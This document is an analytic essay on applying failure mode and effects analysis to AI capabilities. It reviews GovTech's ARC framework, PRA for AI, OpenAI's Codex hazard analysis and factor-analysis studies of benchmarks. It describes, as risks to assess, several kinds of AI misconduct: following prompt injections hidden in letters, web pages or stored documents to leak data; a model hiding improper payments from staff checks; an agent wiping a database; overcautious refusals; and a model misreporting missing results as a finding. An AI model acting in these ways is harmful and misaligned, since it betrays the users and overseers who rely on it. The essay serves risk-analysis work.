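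Stable answers are therefore not necessarily correct. In *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025), 22 models showed no clear change in their answers when the researchers reworded a set of logic questions, but none of the models was very good at them. A model that is wrong in the same way every time passes an invariance test, so an analyst also needs some questions with known answers.

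It is still hard to tell when a set of tests is large enough. Programmers can measure how much of their code a test has run, but *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) points out that such measures don't capture the range of outputs a language model might produce. Some researchers now use AI models to widen the range of tests. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025), a model proposes capabilities and writes the tests for them. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), one model sets tasks for another and reports the results that would surprise a human expert, including surprising successes, for which CheckList had no column.

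### Capabilities that do harm by working

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) distinguishes incompetence-based hazards, in which a system fails at something people want, from competence-based hazards, in which it succeeds at something they don't want. Its examples for reasoning include one of each at the same level of severity. In the first, a system that misunderstands cause and effect makes disastrous decisions while managing a nuclear power plant. In the second, somebody uses a system's impressive planning ability to attack critical infrastructure. Better reasoning would make the first less likely and the second more likely.

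Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence-based hazards to cause the larger harms. They also consider these hazards harder to find, because testers can't find them by checking whether the system meets its specification. A system may reach its goal in a harmful way that nobody had thought to rule out.

The two kinds can also mix. A system may plan well but have a weak grasp of side effects, and so competently carry out an unsafe plan. One of the paper's more extreme examples is a highly capable system that people allow to run large parts of the economy, but that sometimes misunderstands the aims they give it. If it planned badly, nobody would have given it so much control, and its misunderstandings would do less damage. Yet an FMEA worksheet that listed planning separately would show no failure in that row.

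### Failure modes or hazards

Whether competence-based hazards belong in an FMEA depends on how broadly the analyst defines "failure". One option is to count any unwanted effect. This has some precedent, since the Department of Defense's checklist includes operating too soon and failing to stop, and aerospace engineers routinely consider what happens if software performs a function when nobody intended it to. A developer can also write a prohibition, such as "must not give usable instructions for making a nerve agent", so that a usable answer breaches a requirement, just as a valve does if it stays open when it should close. If the developer has installed a filter to block such answers, the FMEA row is conventional, because the filter has failed to perform its required function.

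However, somebody has to think of the prohibition first. An analyst can work out from a pump's function that it might deliver too little or too much, but not from the function "summarise a document" that a blackmailer might use it to search stolen files. Other columns of the worksheet also become harder to fill in. There may be no fault to enter as the cause, and making the unit more reliable, the usual remedy, would make the harm more likely. Prohibitions can also be hard to test. Rhodes and Singer left out 88 rules, all but one of them from the developers' specifications, because testing them would have meant asking models for content that the providers' usage policies prohibit.

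The other option is to admit that the method has become hazard analysis, in which the analyst starts from a harm, such as blackmail, and works back to what could cause it, whether or not anything has failed. This is a better way to find misuse. But the rows of the analysis no longer follow from the functions of the units, so a developer can't claim that going through every unit would have revealed them.

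The search for harms that nobody has yet prohibited is more accurately called hazard analysis. Once a harm is found, the developer can write a prohibition or build a safeguard, and then list a breach of either as a failure in the FMEA. Rows from the hazard analysis and rows from the FMEA can share a worksheet if each row is labeled with its source.

### Summarising a document, row by row

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise discharge letters for patients' family doctors. The unit of analysis might read: "Given a letter in English of up to ten pages, state the diagnosis, every medicine with its dose and any follow-up appointment in no more than 200 words, and add nothing that is not in the letter." The rows below are illustrative, though several of the causes are among the 15 failure modes that *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) describes. The last column separates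 capability from propensity.

| Type | What happens | Possible cause | Depends mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The summary leaves out a medicine | Part of the letter exceeds the amount of text the model can take in | Capability |
| Omission | The model refuses to summarise a letter that mentions an overdose | Safety training has made it too cautious | Propensity |
| Error | The summary gives a dose of 50 mg instead of 5 mg | The model misreads a table | Capability |
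| Excess | The summary includes a diagnosis that is not in the letter | The model produces plausible text without support | Either |
| Excess | The summary includes treatment advice that nobody requested | The model tends to offer extra help | Propensity |
| Wrong time | The model summarises a draft before the hospital doctor has approved it | The model decides for itself when a letter is ready | Propensity |
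| Unwanted success | The summary includes the patient's home address | The model follows an instruction that somebody hid in the letter | Propensity |
| Unwanted success | A blackmailer gets accurate summaries of stolen letters | The model complies with the request | Both |

Some of these failures are hard to notice. Vinay points out that a model gives no warning when text drops out of its context, so a summary that omits a medicine can read as smoothly as a complete one. Refusals are obvious to the user, but statistics may leave them out. Rhodes and Singer exclude refusals from their main compliance score, so a model can raise its score by refusing selectively. They propose a separate measure for this, and a worksheet likewise needs a separate row for refusals.

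An analyst can often tell a capability problem from a propensity problem by asking the model directly. If a summary leaves out a medicine but the model names it when asked to list every medicine in the letter, the model was able to find it, and the hospital might solve the problem by changing the model's instructions. If the model still misses the medicine, the hospital needs a better model, shorter letters or a person to check the result. The invented diagnosis is labelled "either" because the same kind of test could show it to be a capability problem or a propensity problem.

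In the blackmail row, the chance that a request succeeds is the chance that the model complies multiplied by the chance that its summary is usable when it complies. Suppose a model complies with 2% of such requests and half of its summaries are usable, so the blackmailer succeeds 1% of the time. If an upgrade makes 98% of its summaries usable, the success rate almost doubles, to 1.96%, even though the model is no more willing to help. If the upgrade also makes the model comply with 10% of requests, the rate rises to 9.8%.

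A test of summarising ability would detect the first change but not the second. The hospital would also see fewer missing medicines and wrong doses after the upgrade, so if it measured only the accuracy of the summaries, it would record the new model as safer. Wisakanto and colleagues similarly say that a system's propensity to use its capabilities towards particular goals is hard to measure with benchmarks.

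## Methods that list failures capability by capability

The hospital's table covered one capability of one system. An organisation that runs many AI systems needs a procedure for producing such rows, ideally one that also finds failures its staff would not have thought of. Three published methods use capabilities for this in different ways. Singapore's GovTech uses them as headings in a risk register. The Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) for AI framework uses them as starting points in a search for hazards. Earlier, a team at OpenAI tested a model's capabilities to judge how likely some hazards were.

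### A register of what agents can do

GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework is meant for organisations that deploy agents. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) lists 13 capabilities (actions an agent can carry out by itself) in three groups.

| Group | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Cognitive | Planning and goal management; agent delegation; tool use |
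| Interaction | Natural language communication; multimodal understanding and generation; official communication; business transactions; internet and search access; computer use; other programmatic interfaces |
| Operational | Code execution; file and data management; system management |

"Official communication" means publishing statements in an organisation's name without a human check. "Computer use" means operating a computer by moving the mouse, clicking and typing. Every agent also has four components (a language model, tools, instructions and memory) and three design features (the arrangement of agents, their access rights, and monitoring). Developers must consider the risks from these components and features for every system.

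The cognitive group fits the definition awkwardly. The model plans before it acts, and a developer has to judge whether it plans enough to count. In one example, Khoo and colleagues decide that an agent that searches the web lacks "tool use" because it has only one tool and never has to choose. Another developer could reasonably have decided that the agent has this capability.

Khoo and colleagues prefer capabilities to tools because tools are too numerous and change too fast. Google SERP, Serper, SerpAPI and Perplexity's search service all let an agent search the web, while a single connector to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, lets an agent both submit code and read other people's proposed changes. Separate rules for every tool would soon become outdated and inconsistent. Sorting by capability also lets an organisation be stricter with systems that can do more. People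 without technical training understand the risks of an action more easily than those of a piece of software.

The point about tools is persuasive. If a company switches from one search service to another, the row for internet access doesn't change, which helps to meet FMEA's requirement for a fixed list of units. The number of capabilities is a poorer guide to risk, because an agent with only code execution could do most of what the other capabilities cover. One of the framework's recommended controls reduces this problem by confining generated code to an isolated environment with no network access by default.

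To write a risk, an analyst combines a capability, component or design feature with one of three failure modes and at least one of nine hazard categories. The failure modes are agent failure (the agent performs badly, is unreliable or pursues the wrong aims), external manipulation (somebody tricks it) and tool or resource malfunction. Four hazard categories concern security: data, applications, infrastructure and networks, and identity and access. The other five concern safety:

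- illegal activities, including those involving chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive materials
- discriminatory or hateful content
- other inappropriate content
- harm to users
- misrepresentation, which covers the spread of false information

For example, pairing the file and data management capability with agent failure gives the case of an agent that overwhelms a database with inefficient or repeated queries, which is a hazard to applications and infrastructure.

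An engineer filling in a conventional FMEA would put these three failure modes in the cause column. An agent that pays invoices could pay the wrong amount, pay twice, pay late or not pay at all, and a weak model, an attacker or a faulty payment service could cause any of these. The framework lists each type of cause for an analyst to consider, but not the different ways a payment can go wrong.

Thirteen capabilities and three failure modes give 39 combinations to consider. The draft register in the paper contains 28 capability risks, plus 18 for components and design, but it doesn't record which failure mode each belongs to, so its gaps are hard to see. The two risks under business transactions, unauthorised payments and leaked credentials, don't cover an agent that pays twice because the payment service timed out. Natural language communication has no risks listed under it. The six that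 apply, such as invented facts and unqualified medical advice, appear only under multimodal understanding and generation, although an earlier web version, GovTech's *Capability Risks*, listed them under both.

### Two hypothetical agents

To use the register, a developer declares a system's capabilities, looks up the risks that come with them, and scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. The organisation sets a minimum for each score, and a risk that reaches both minimums counts as relevant. The developer then adopts or adapts the controls listed for the relevant risks and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

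Khoo and colleagues apply this method to two imaginary systems. One of them, Researcher, resembles the "deep research" products of OpenAI and Perplexity. A user asks a question, and the agent plans its research, searches the web and writes a report. Its capabilities are planning and goal management, natural language communication, and internet and search access. These capabilities, together with the system's components and design features, give it 38 applicable risks.

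One of the 38 risks is prompt injection through malicious websites, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them. It scores 4 for impact because the damage could spread beyond the system and hurt the company's reputation. It scores 5 for likelihood because attackers have already done it several times and need no access to the system. The company's minimums are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so the risk is relevant. The suggested controls are a detector for such attacks, a filter on web content before it enters the prompt, and a structured search interface in place of copying whole pages. Ten of the 38 risks are relevant, with 17 controls between them.

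Vibe Coder resembles products such as Replit, which let people without technical training create web apps by describing them. It writes the code, runs the app for the user to preview, and installs it in a staging environment, which is used for testing and not by the public. It has seven capabilities, including code execution and system management, and 48 applicable risks. One risk is that it overwrites or deletes database tables or files. This risk scores 3 for impact because the app never goes into public use, and 4 for likelihood because a Replit agent had already wiped a company's database. Here the minimum scores for a relevant risk are 3 for impact and 3 for likelihood, and 25 risks meet them.

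Researcher thus keeps about a quarter of its risks and Vibe Coder about half. Khoo and colleagues attribute Vibe Coder's higher number partly to its greater powers and partly to its company's lower minimum for likelihood. An outsider therefore can't compare two systems by their counts of relevant risks without knowing the organisations' minimums.

The totals also disagree with the register printed in the same paper. The register lists only 46 risks, so 48 cannot apply to Vibe Coder. Its rows show 28 applying to Researcher and 37 to Vibe Coder. The detailed assessment of Researcher marks nine risks as relevant, not ten. The ten risk numbers in the main text go as high as 54, so the totals probably come from an earlier, longer register. These discrepancies don't affect the logic of the method, but they would matter in a safety case, where a reviewer has to trace each control back to a numbered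 row.

A more serious weakness is that a risk counts as relevant only if it reaches the minimums for both impact and likelihood. Researcher's developers have to deal with controversial content, which scores 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, but they could ignore a potentially catastrophic risk that scored 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood. An organisation could avoid this by treating every risk with the highest impact score as relevant.

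### Keeping only documented risks

Some combinations of capability, failure mode and hazard make no sense, and a register of all of them would be too long to use. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry case studies support. The web version followed this rule for all 45 of its capability risks. For example, GovTech supported the risk of inaccurate promises to the public with a news story about people "buying" new Chevrolets for $1 from a chatbot based on ChatGPT.

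The rule keeps the register short and gives reviewers something to check. It also allows failures that have not yet hurt anyone, because a laboratory demonstration counts as research. But it departs from the usual practice in FMEA, where an engineer lists a jammed valve because the valve could jam, even if none ever has. Capabilities have the fewest documented failures when they are new, which is when an organisation most needs warning.

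Missing evidence also lowers the likelihood scores. Researcher's assessment gives leaking personal information a likelihood of only 3, below the minimum, because nobody had shown that the known attacks work against web search agents. Copying copyrighted text scores 2 for a similar reason. A failure must therefore have been documented somewhere to enter the register, and it often must have been documented in a similar kind of system before anyone has to act on it.

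Khoo and colleagues reply in effect that the register is a starting point, which organisations should review regularly and update as new threats appear. This works for frequent and fairly mild failures, because organisations can add them to the register after the first few cases and later systems benefit. It doesn't work for a rare and severe failure, because the register gains a row only after a documented case, and the first such case may be the disaster that the register should have prevented.

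The framework leaves room for a remedy, since Khoo and colleagues describe evidence as one helpful criterion and tell organisations to use their discretion. An organisation could keep a second list of plausible but undocumented failures, such as the duplicate payment, give each an owner, and test for them before deployment. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically, so it is still unknown whether developers find more failures with the register than without it.

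### Raising one capability at a time

PRA for AI starts from what a system might become able to do, so it can identify failures that have not happened before. It adapts probabilistic risk assessment, a method common in the nuclear industry, where engineers estimate how likely each sequence of events is to damage a reactor's core. Wisakanto and colleagues define a capability much more broadly than GovTech does, as an ability to perform specific tasks or functions, from recognising patterns to complex planning, and they include abilities that nobody intended.

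They organise the search with a five-level taxonomy. The top level has four categories: capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances and impact domains, which are the parts of life where harm occurs. The second level has ten groups, and the third has 61 "aspects", of which 32 are capabilities. The fourth level consists of clusters of related hazards, and the fifth of individual hazards.

| Group | Aspects listed under capabilities |
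|---|---|
| Reasoning | Deductive, inductive, moral and generative inferential reasoning; frequency of learning; pathfinding; recursion; integrative cognitive orchestration |
| Agency | Persistence of intent; autonomy; meta-agency; situational awareness; autonomous data management; autonomous system extension |
| General knowledge structure | Knowledge plasticity; world model richness; agentic, conditional, descriptive, episodic, procedural and semantic knowledge |
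| Environment interaction | Programmatic tool use; physical and socio-cultural actuation; world accessibility; sensor understanding |
| Richness of engagement | Multilinguality; cognitive offloading; capacity and resolution; multimodal engagement; psychosocial navigation |

Several of these are not abilities in the ordinary sense. Persistence of intent sounds more like a propensity, and frequency of learning is a rate. "Programmatic tool use" is a capability while "tool accessibility" is an affordance, and one hazard could belong under both. Wisakanto and colleagues allow such overlaps deliberately, so that fewer hazards fit no category. Unlike in an FMEA worksheet, overlaps in a list of prompts for finding hazards only lead to some repeated work.

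Assessors fill in the lower two levels. The framework gives examples and suggests sources of others, such as MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hacking techniques. An assessor who reads its entry on phishing, for instance, might add fraudulent emails that an AI system tailors to each victim. The project's web page on the taxonomy, PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification*, sets out only the top three levels and lists examples of the others as forthcoming. The spreadsheet that comes with the framework has more.

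Assessors use bottleneck analysis to get from an aspect to a hazard. They suppose that one aspect rises to the highest level plausible for the system while all the others stay where they are, then ask what new harms become possible and at what level. The name comes from the idea that a weak capability may be the only thing preventing a harm. The highest plausible level can be well above what the system shows in ordinary use, because it has to allow for the ways people might reconfigure and use the system.

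For the company that pays its suppliers through a language model, an assessor studying "world model richness" would hold the system's permissions and knowledge of accounting fixed. The framework rates world model richness on a nine-level scale. At level 3, a system can accurately simulate the direct consequences of its own outputs. At level 5 it can reason about alternatives and long-term effects, and at level 6 it can model what other people or AI systems might do. A level 3 system might pay the wrong supplier. A level 6 system could also predict which payments the staff are likely to check, and might hide an improper payment among the rest. The higher level makes a different kind of harm possible without any new permissions.

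The top of the scale is less useful. Level 8 refers to "alternate planes of existence", and it's hard to see how anyone could test whether a system has reached that level.

In bottleneck analysis, an assessor using PRA for AI supposes that one aspect gets better while the rest stay the same. This is nearly the reverse of FMEA, in which the analyst supposes that one unit gets worse while the rest work normally. Both methods do this to keep the work manageable, and PRA for AI has an optional further step for interactions between aspects. But capabilities seldom improve alone. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for reasoning and for knowledge ranked models in much the same way, which suggests that a better model will often be better at both. A system with excellent planning and unchanged knowledge may never exist. Bottleneck analysis is therefore more useful for suggesting scenarios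 than for predicting what the next model will do.

### From a scenario to a score

Assessors turn each idea into a chain of events that leads from an aspect of the system to a harm. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a system that can add outside documents to its own knowledge base, an ability that comes under "autonomous data management". An attacker writes a document with hidden instructions, and the system stores it. Later the system retrieves the document while answering a routine question, follows the instructions and sends sensitive data to an outsider. Assessors can build such a chain forwards from the capability or backwards from the harm.

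Assessors then score the chain's severity from 1 (at least one death or $10 million of damage) to 6 (at least 500 million deaths). They score its likelihood from 0 to 8, with most levels spanning a factor of ten. To estimate likelihood, they break the chain into steps and multiply together the probability of each step given the earlier ones.

Suppose assessors estimate a 10% chance that somebody will try to use a system to attack a power grid within a year. In a red-teaming exercise, where testers act as attackers, 30% of attempts get past the safety filter. The assessors guess that 2% of the attempts that get through would cause severe harm. The probability of severe harm is then 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.02, or 6 in 10,000, which is likelihood level 5. If the harm would be at severity level 3 (at least 700 deaths or $7 billion of damage), the framework's table gives a risk level of 4 out of 9. A filter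 that let through only 3% of attempts would cut the probability to 6 in 100,000 and the risk level to 3.

The bands are wide because assessors have little evidence for many of the steps. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that the estimates are partly subjective and may not be perfectly reproducible. When a team does the assessment, its members estimate independently, then compare their reasons wherever their estimates differ widely. They don't have to agree, and the final score is the highest estimate remaining after the discussion. A report card shows the highest risk level found in each group of aspects.

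Under this scoring rule, a score can depend on how thoroughly the assessors searched. Wisakanto and colleagues say that it is impossible to enumerate every way AI could cause harm, so assessors sample hazards instead. They put breadth before depth and would accept "a mediocre answer to the right question". The report card shows the highest level among the scenarios that the assessors wrote down, so finding another scenario can raise a score but never lower it. A low score may therefore mean that the system is safe or that the assessors stopped searching early.

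The framework has no fixed rule for when to stop sampling. Assessors decide for each aspect whether they have sampled enough, and record why. The framework has eleven protocols of different depth, and each assessment carries a code for the protocol used, so readers can avoid comparing a quick assessment with a thorough one.

Assessors using PRA for AI choose the pathways that look most severe at the outset, guided partly by well-known threats. This is a sensible use of limited time, but they can't estimate how many hazards they have missed, as they could with a random sample. Choosing this way may also lead them back to the commonly discussed risks that the taxonomy should help them get beyond.

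In 2025 Wisakanto and colleagues said they planned to publish case studies, which would show how well the method works in practice. That November, PRA for AI's home page, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, still offered the November 2024 alpha version of the workbook and listed no finished assessment of any model. Experts who reviewed the framework liked how it breaks down complex scenarios and asked for exercises to help assessors calibrate their estimates. Their feedback is weaker evidence than the user studies of CheckList. Nobody has shown that two teams using PRA for AI would find similar hazards in the same system.

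### An early hazard analysis of Codex

OpenAI had applied a simpler method several years earlier to a real model, Codex. Codex was a GPT language model further trained on public code from GitHub, and it could write programs from written instructions. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes the company's analysis of the hazards of offering Codex to outside users.

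"A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models" starts by testing what Codex could do, and acknowledges that this order may seem strange. Engineers normally know what a system can do and how it tends to fail before they start a risk assessment, but nobody knew this for Codex. The tests measured how well Codex could write code to meet increasingly complex specifications, and the paper breaks this capability down into several kinds of reasoning that programmers need.

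Codex did well with two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. It could follow simple conditions, such as when to leave a loop. It failed every test of concurrency, in which several processes run at once without interfering with one another. It was best at writing a single function or module and could not design a program spread over several modules. Changing one important word in a prompt often determined whether the code was correct, so Khlaaf and colleagues were reluctant to say definitively which requirements Codex met. An expert also had to interpret the outputs by hand.

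For the hazard analysis itself, they looked at six sources of hazards:

- applications
- alignment, meaning how far the model's behaviour matches what users intend
- system design and implementation
- regulation and law
- defence and security
- economic and environmental impacts

Each row of their table gives a hazard, the events that could trigger it, its effects, a risk rating, the controls, the rating after those controls, and a way to check that the controls work. The table is closer to an FMEA worksheet than anything in the two later frameworks. But its rows start from hazards, so it has no column for a unit or its function.

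The rating combines a number for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), with a letter for probability, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). One sample row, on hostile groups using Codex to build weapons or aerospace systems, is rated 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because the tests had shown that Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified problems. Under the framework, managers could accept a 1E risk after reviewing it. A 1D risk would have required a decision by senior management, and a 1C risk would have required OpenAI to stop operations and fix the problem at once. If the model became more capable, the decision could therefore change even though the hazard and its severity stayed the same.

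Khlaaf and colleagues wrote that the risk might grow as the model advanced, and they listed continuous evaluation of its capabilities as the check for that row. Later coding systems have passed the limit on which the rating was based. GovTech's Vibe Coder is hypothetical, but similar real products generate whole web apps, both front end and back end, from a plain-language description. Anyone analysing such a product would have to re-estimate the probability.

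The capability tests were little help in identifying some of the other hazards. In another sample row, a programmer's code already contains a bug and Codex adds further defects while completing it. Khlaaf and colleagues put this under alignment, and it is largely a matter of propensity, since a model able to write sound code might still imitate the faulty code in front of it. They rated it 2B (unacceptable) and expected security tools, further training and clear documentation to bring it down to 2C (undesirable). They also listed breaches of software licences, the loss of programming jobs and heavy energy use. No test of concurrency or variables would have pointed to those, so the hazards the team found depended more on the list of six sources than on the capability tests.

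The analysis is also limited mainly to uses in which the model generates code, and for lack of space the paper lists only the more pressing hazards. The probabilities are qualitative judgements, and Khlaaf and colleagues say it is still an open question how much each control reduces a risk. Even so, of the three methods, only theirs has a published account that reports findings about a real model.

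### How the methods compare

None of these works contains an FMEA of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) with capabilities as the rows. Khlaaf and colleagues analysed a leading code model of its day, but organised the analysis by hazard. Khoo and colleagues organise much of their register by capability, but apply it to imaginary agents. None of the three methods specifies a required level of performance for each capability, like the 15 seconds allowed for the shutdown valve, so an analyst would have to write those requirements before turning any of the methods into an FMEA.

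| Method | What counts as a capability | What analysts combine it with | Does it claim to be complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Framework (Khoo and colleagues) | An action an agent can take by itself with its tools; 13 in all | Three failure modes and nine hazard categories | No. The draft register covers most of the major risks and needs regular updates |
| PRA for AI (Wisakanto and colleagues) | An ability to perform tasks or functions, intended or not; 32 aspects | Domain knowledge, affordances and impact domains, linked by chains of events | No. The upper levels aim for broad coverage, but assessors only sample hazards |
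| Codex hazard analysis (Khlaaf and colleagues) | Writing code that meets increasingly complex specifications | Hazards from six sources; test results inform the probability ratings | No. The team aimed for wide coverage and published only the more pressing hazards |

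## Whether a list of capabilities can be complete

Khoo, Wisakanto, Khlaaf and their colleagues did not claim that their methods find every failure. An FMEA built on a better list of capabilities might support that claim, but only if the list were complete, and people use "complete" to mean three different things.

A list of capabilities covers everything if each thing the model can do falls under some entry. Even a list with only two entries, "arithmetic" and "other", does this. Staff can record surprises under "other", but an analyst can't trace the causes and effects of a failure nobody has named.

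A list is closed if nothing found later will need its own entry. The parts list for a pump is closed because the manufacturer built the pump from it.

A list is useful for FMEA if an analyst can write down the ways each entry can fail. This is possible for "Stop the flow within 15 seconds" but not for "Reasoning", because reasoning can go wrong in as many ways as there are things to reason about.

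FMEA needs a list that gives every unit a row and contains only rows that an analyst can fill in.

### The granularity dilemma

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tried to list everything that goes into AI research and development at a leading company. It divides the work into six categories and more than sixty tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Epoch drew the list from published work and brainstorming, and asked readers to point out any tasks it had missed.

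A list of sixty tasks is still fairly coarse. The table below divides one example into smaller and smaller parts, from the whole field down to a single step in an experiment. The "token budget" in the last row is the limit on how much text a model may produce in one run.

| Entry | Entries needed to cover AI research at this level | Ways it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Do AI research | One | Too varied to list |
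| Run a pilot experiment | Dozens | Some are obvious, such as too few runs or a misread result, but the list has no clear end |
| Set a token budget that lets each model finish its answer | Nobody knows | Too low, too high, missing, or applied to the wrong model |

The failure in the last row has happened. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the token budget too low in a pilot experiment, so that 22% of the runs returned no answer. The model then treated the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. An analyst with a row for token budgets would quickly have written "too low" in it. But an analyst who thought of token budgets would also have needed rows for random seeds, file formats, time limits and much else, and would have had no drawing of the system to show when the list was complete.

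The difficulty can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. An FMEA is complete only if its list of units is closed and an analyst can list the failures of each unit.
2. An analyst can list the failures of a unit only if the unit has a requirement that it can break in a small number of ways.
3. If entries are broad enough for a short list to cover a general-purpose model, each entry takes in many tasks with different requirements.
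4. If entries are narrow enough to have one clear requirement each, there are too many to write down, and nobody has a rule that generates them all.

Therefore, no list of capabilities at a single level of detail is adequate for FMEA. The first two premises come from the method. The other two are claims about AI models that evidence could overturn. For example, if a handful of underlying abilities governed everything a model does, a broad entry might fail in only a few regular ways.

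Engineers usually deal with this problem by mixing levels of detail. An analyst who followed Lundteigen and Rausand's advice could save a great deal of work by keeping "write poetry" as one entry and dividing only capabilities such as "give medical advice", where a failure could be serious, into hundreds. However, the analyst would have to guess whether an undivided capability contains anything dangerous, without a drawing like the one that shows a ship's engineer what is inside an undivided valve.

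### The case for a short list

The best evidence for a short list comes from factor analysis, a technique that psychologists developed to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. It looks for a few hidden variables, called factors, that would account for the correlations between many test scores. Applied to AI, it treats each model as a person sitting the tests. With two factors, the score of model *m* on test *i* is roughly

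score<sub>*im*</sub> = *a<sub>i</sub>F<sub>m</sub>* + *b<sub>i</sub>G<sub>m</sub>* + remainder<sub>*im*</sub>

where *F<sub>m</sub>* and *G<sub>m</sub>* are the model's levels on the factors, and *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* measure how strongly the test depends on each. If the remainders are small, two numbers per model nearly reproduce the whole table of scores.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variation, and the researchers interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Models trained to follow instructions scored higher on reasoning but lower on language modelling, which gives some support to treating the factors as units that can fail separately.

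The statistical fit was somewhat poor with so few models, although a second method designed for small samples gave similar factors. That method assigned one task, based on the American law school entrance exam, to none of the three factors. Burnell and colleagues warn against treating their result as a full account of what models can do, because the factors depend on which tasks are analyzed. Their tasks left out creative writing, for example.

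A year later, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied a related technique, principal component analysis, to 77 models' scores on eight benchmarks. The first component was a weighted average of all the scores and explained nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, the third mainly programming, and all three together explained about 97%.

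Ruan and colleagues also used simple benchmarks and models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, which none of those benchmarks tested. This supports a short list more strongly than a high percentage of variation explained would alone, because a summary that predicts results on new kinds of task has captured something real about the models.

The models in both studies are now very old, but the pattern has lasted. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor behind scores on ten popular benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found much the same on twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or tool use by agents.

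| Study | Models | Tests | Factors or components | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 82% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | 3 | About 97% (the first alone, nearly 80%) |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | 79% |

The last two rows are not independent, because both sets of scores come from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Zhu also counts a model more than once if it ran with different settings for how long to reason.

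The Epoch Capabilities Index reduces the list of capabilities to one number for each model. The research behind it, which Zhu summarises, placed 38 benchmarks and 179 models on a single scale.

Other short lists come from theory. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) divides general intelligence into ten domains, such as mathematical ability, working memory and speed, and gives each a tenth of the total score. The OECD's AI capability indicators (2025) have nine scales, and Google DeepMind's cognitive taxonomy (2026) has ten faculties. The similar lengths of these lists don't show that they agree, since all three draw on research into human abilities and their entries differ. For example, the OECD has scales for manipulating objects and for robotic intelligence, while *A Definition of AGI* leaves out physical skills.

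*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) proposes what may be the most useful short list for analyzing failures. Zhou and colleagues rate how much each test question demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a particular field. They then estimate the level of demand a model can handle on each scale and use this profile to predict which new questions it will get right. Their study covered 15 language models and 63 tasks.

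This gives every entry the same failure mode, which is that a task demands more than the model can deliver. An analyst could write 18 such rows quickly, and they would help with the likelihood column, since a hospital could rate its discharge letters on the scales and see which ones are too hard. The rows would help much less with effects, because "The letter demanded too much attention" doesn't indicate whether the summary will leave out a medicine or invent one.

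### Why few factors don't mean few failures

Suppose researchers tested children aged 5 to 15 on reading, running and arithmetic. A single factor, age, would explain most of the differences between them, but a child who runs fast could still be dyslexic.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that factor analyses of benchmark scores often end up measuring model size, because bigger models do better at almost everything. Developers seldom publish the sizes of leading models, so Zhu used release dates instead and found that they accounted for half of the variation in the dominant factor. This factor reflects a real difference, since later models are more capable. But much of it reflects the general progress of the field, and a particular model can still have any number of separate weaknesses.

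Factors also describe only differences between models. If every model in the sample misreads the same kind of table, the mistake lowers all their scores and creates no difference for a factor to explain. This kind of shared failure may be the most important one for an analyst to know about, since switching to another supplier won't fix it.

A third problem is that scores are averages. For example, general ability might make models' benchmark scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, while 100 separate defects each lower a model's score by 0.3 points. If each model has each defect with a probability of one half, independently of the rest, the defects together add a variance of 100 × 0.3² × 0.25, or 2.25, to the variance of 100 from general ability. General ability then explains about 98% of the variation in scores, even though there are 100 failure modes. One of them could be a tendency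 to misread doses in tables, which would matter far more to a hospital than a 0.3-point drop suggests.

The number of factors is less settled than the table suggests. According to Zhu, another team extracted eight factors from 60 models and 44 benchmarks, and the number depends as much on the statistical rule for when to stop extracting factors as on the data.

Zhu therefore added a second kind of test. He hid each benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven, first with one factor and then with three, although none of the usual rules would have kept more than one. For the four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, using three factors reduced the average squared error by 0.037, on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. This small gain appeared only with linear prediction methods, which fitted best. With methods based on decision trees, three factors did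 worse than one. The result still suggests that models have strengths and weaknesses that a single number doesn't capture, even when the standard tests find a single factor.

### The case for a long list

A complete list of capabilities would be extremely long if the theory in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) is correct. The paper suggests that a network's knowledge comes in discrete pieces, called quanta, each of which is either learned or not. Under this theory, a model learns the most frequently used quanta first. One quantum might be how to continue a numbered list, and another a fact that comes up once in a million pages.

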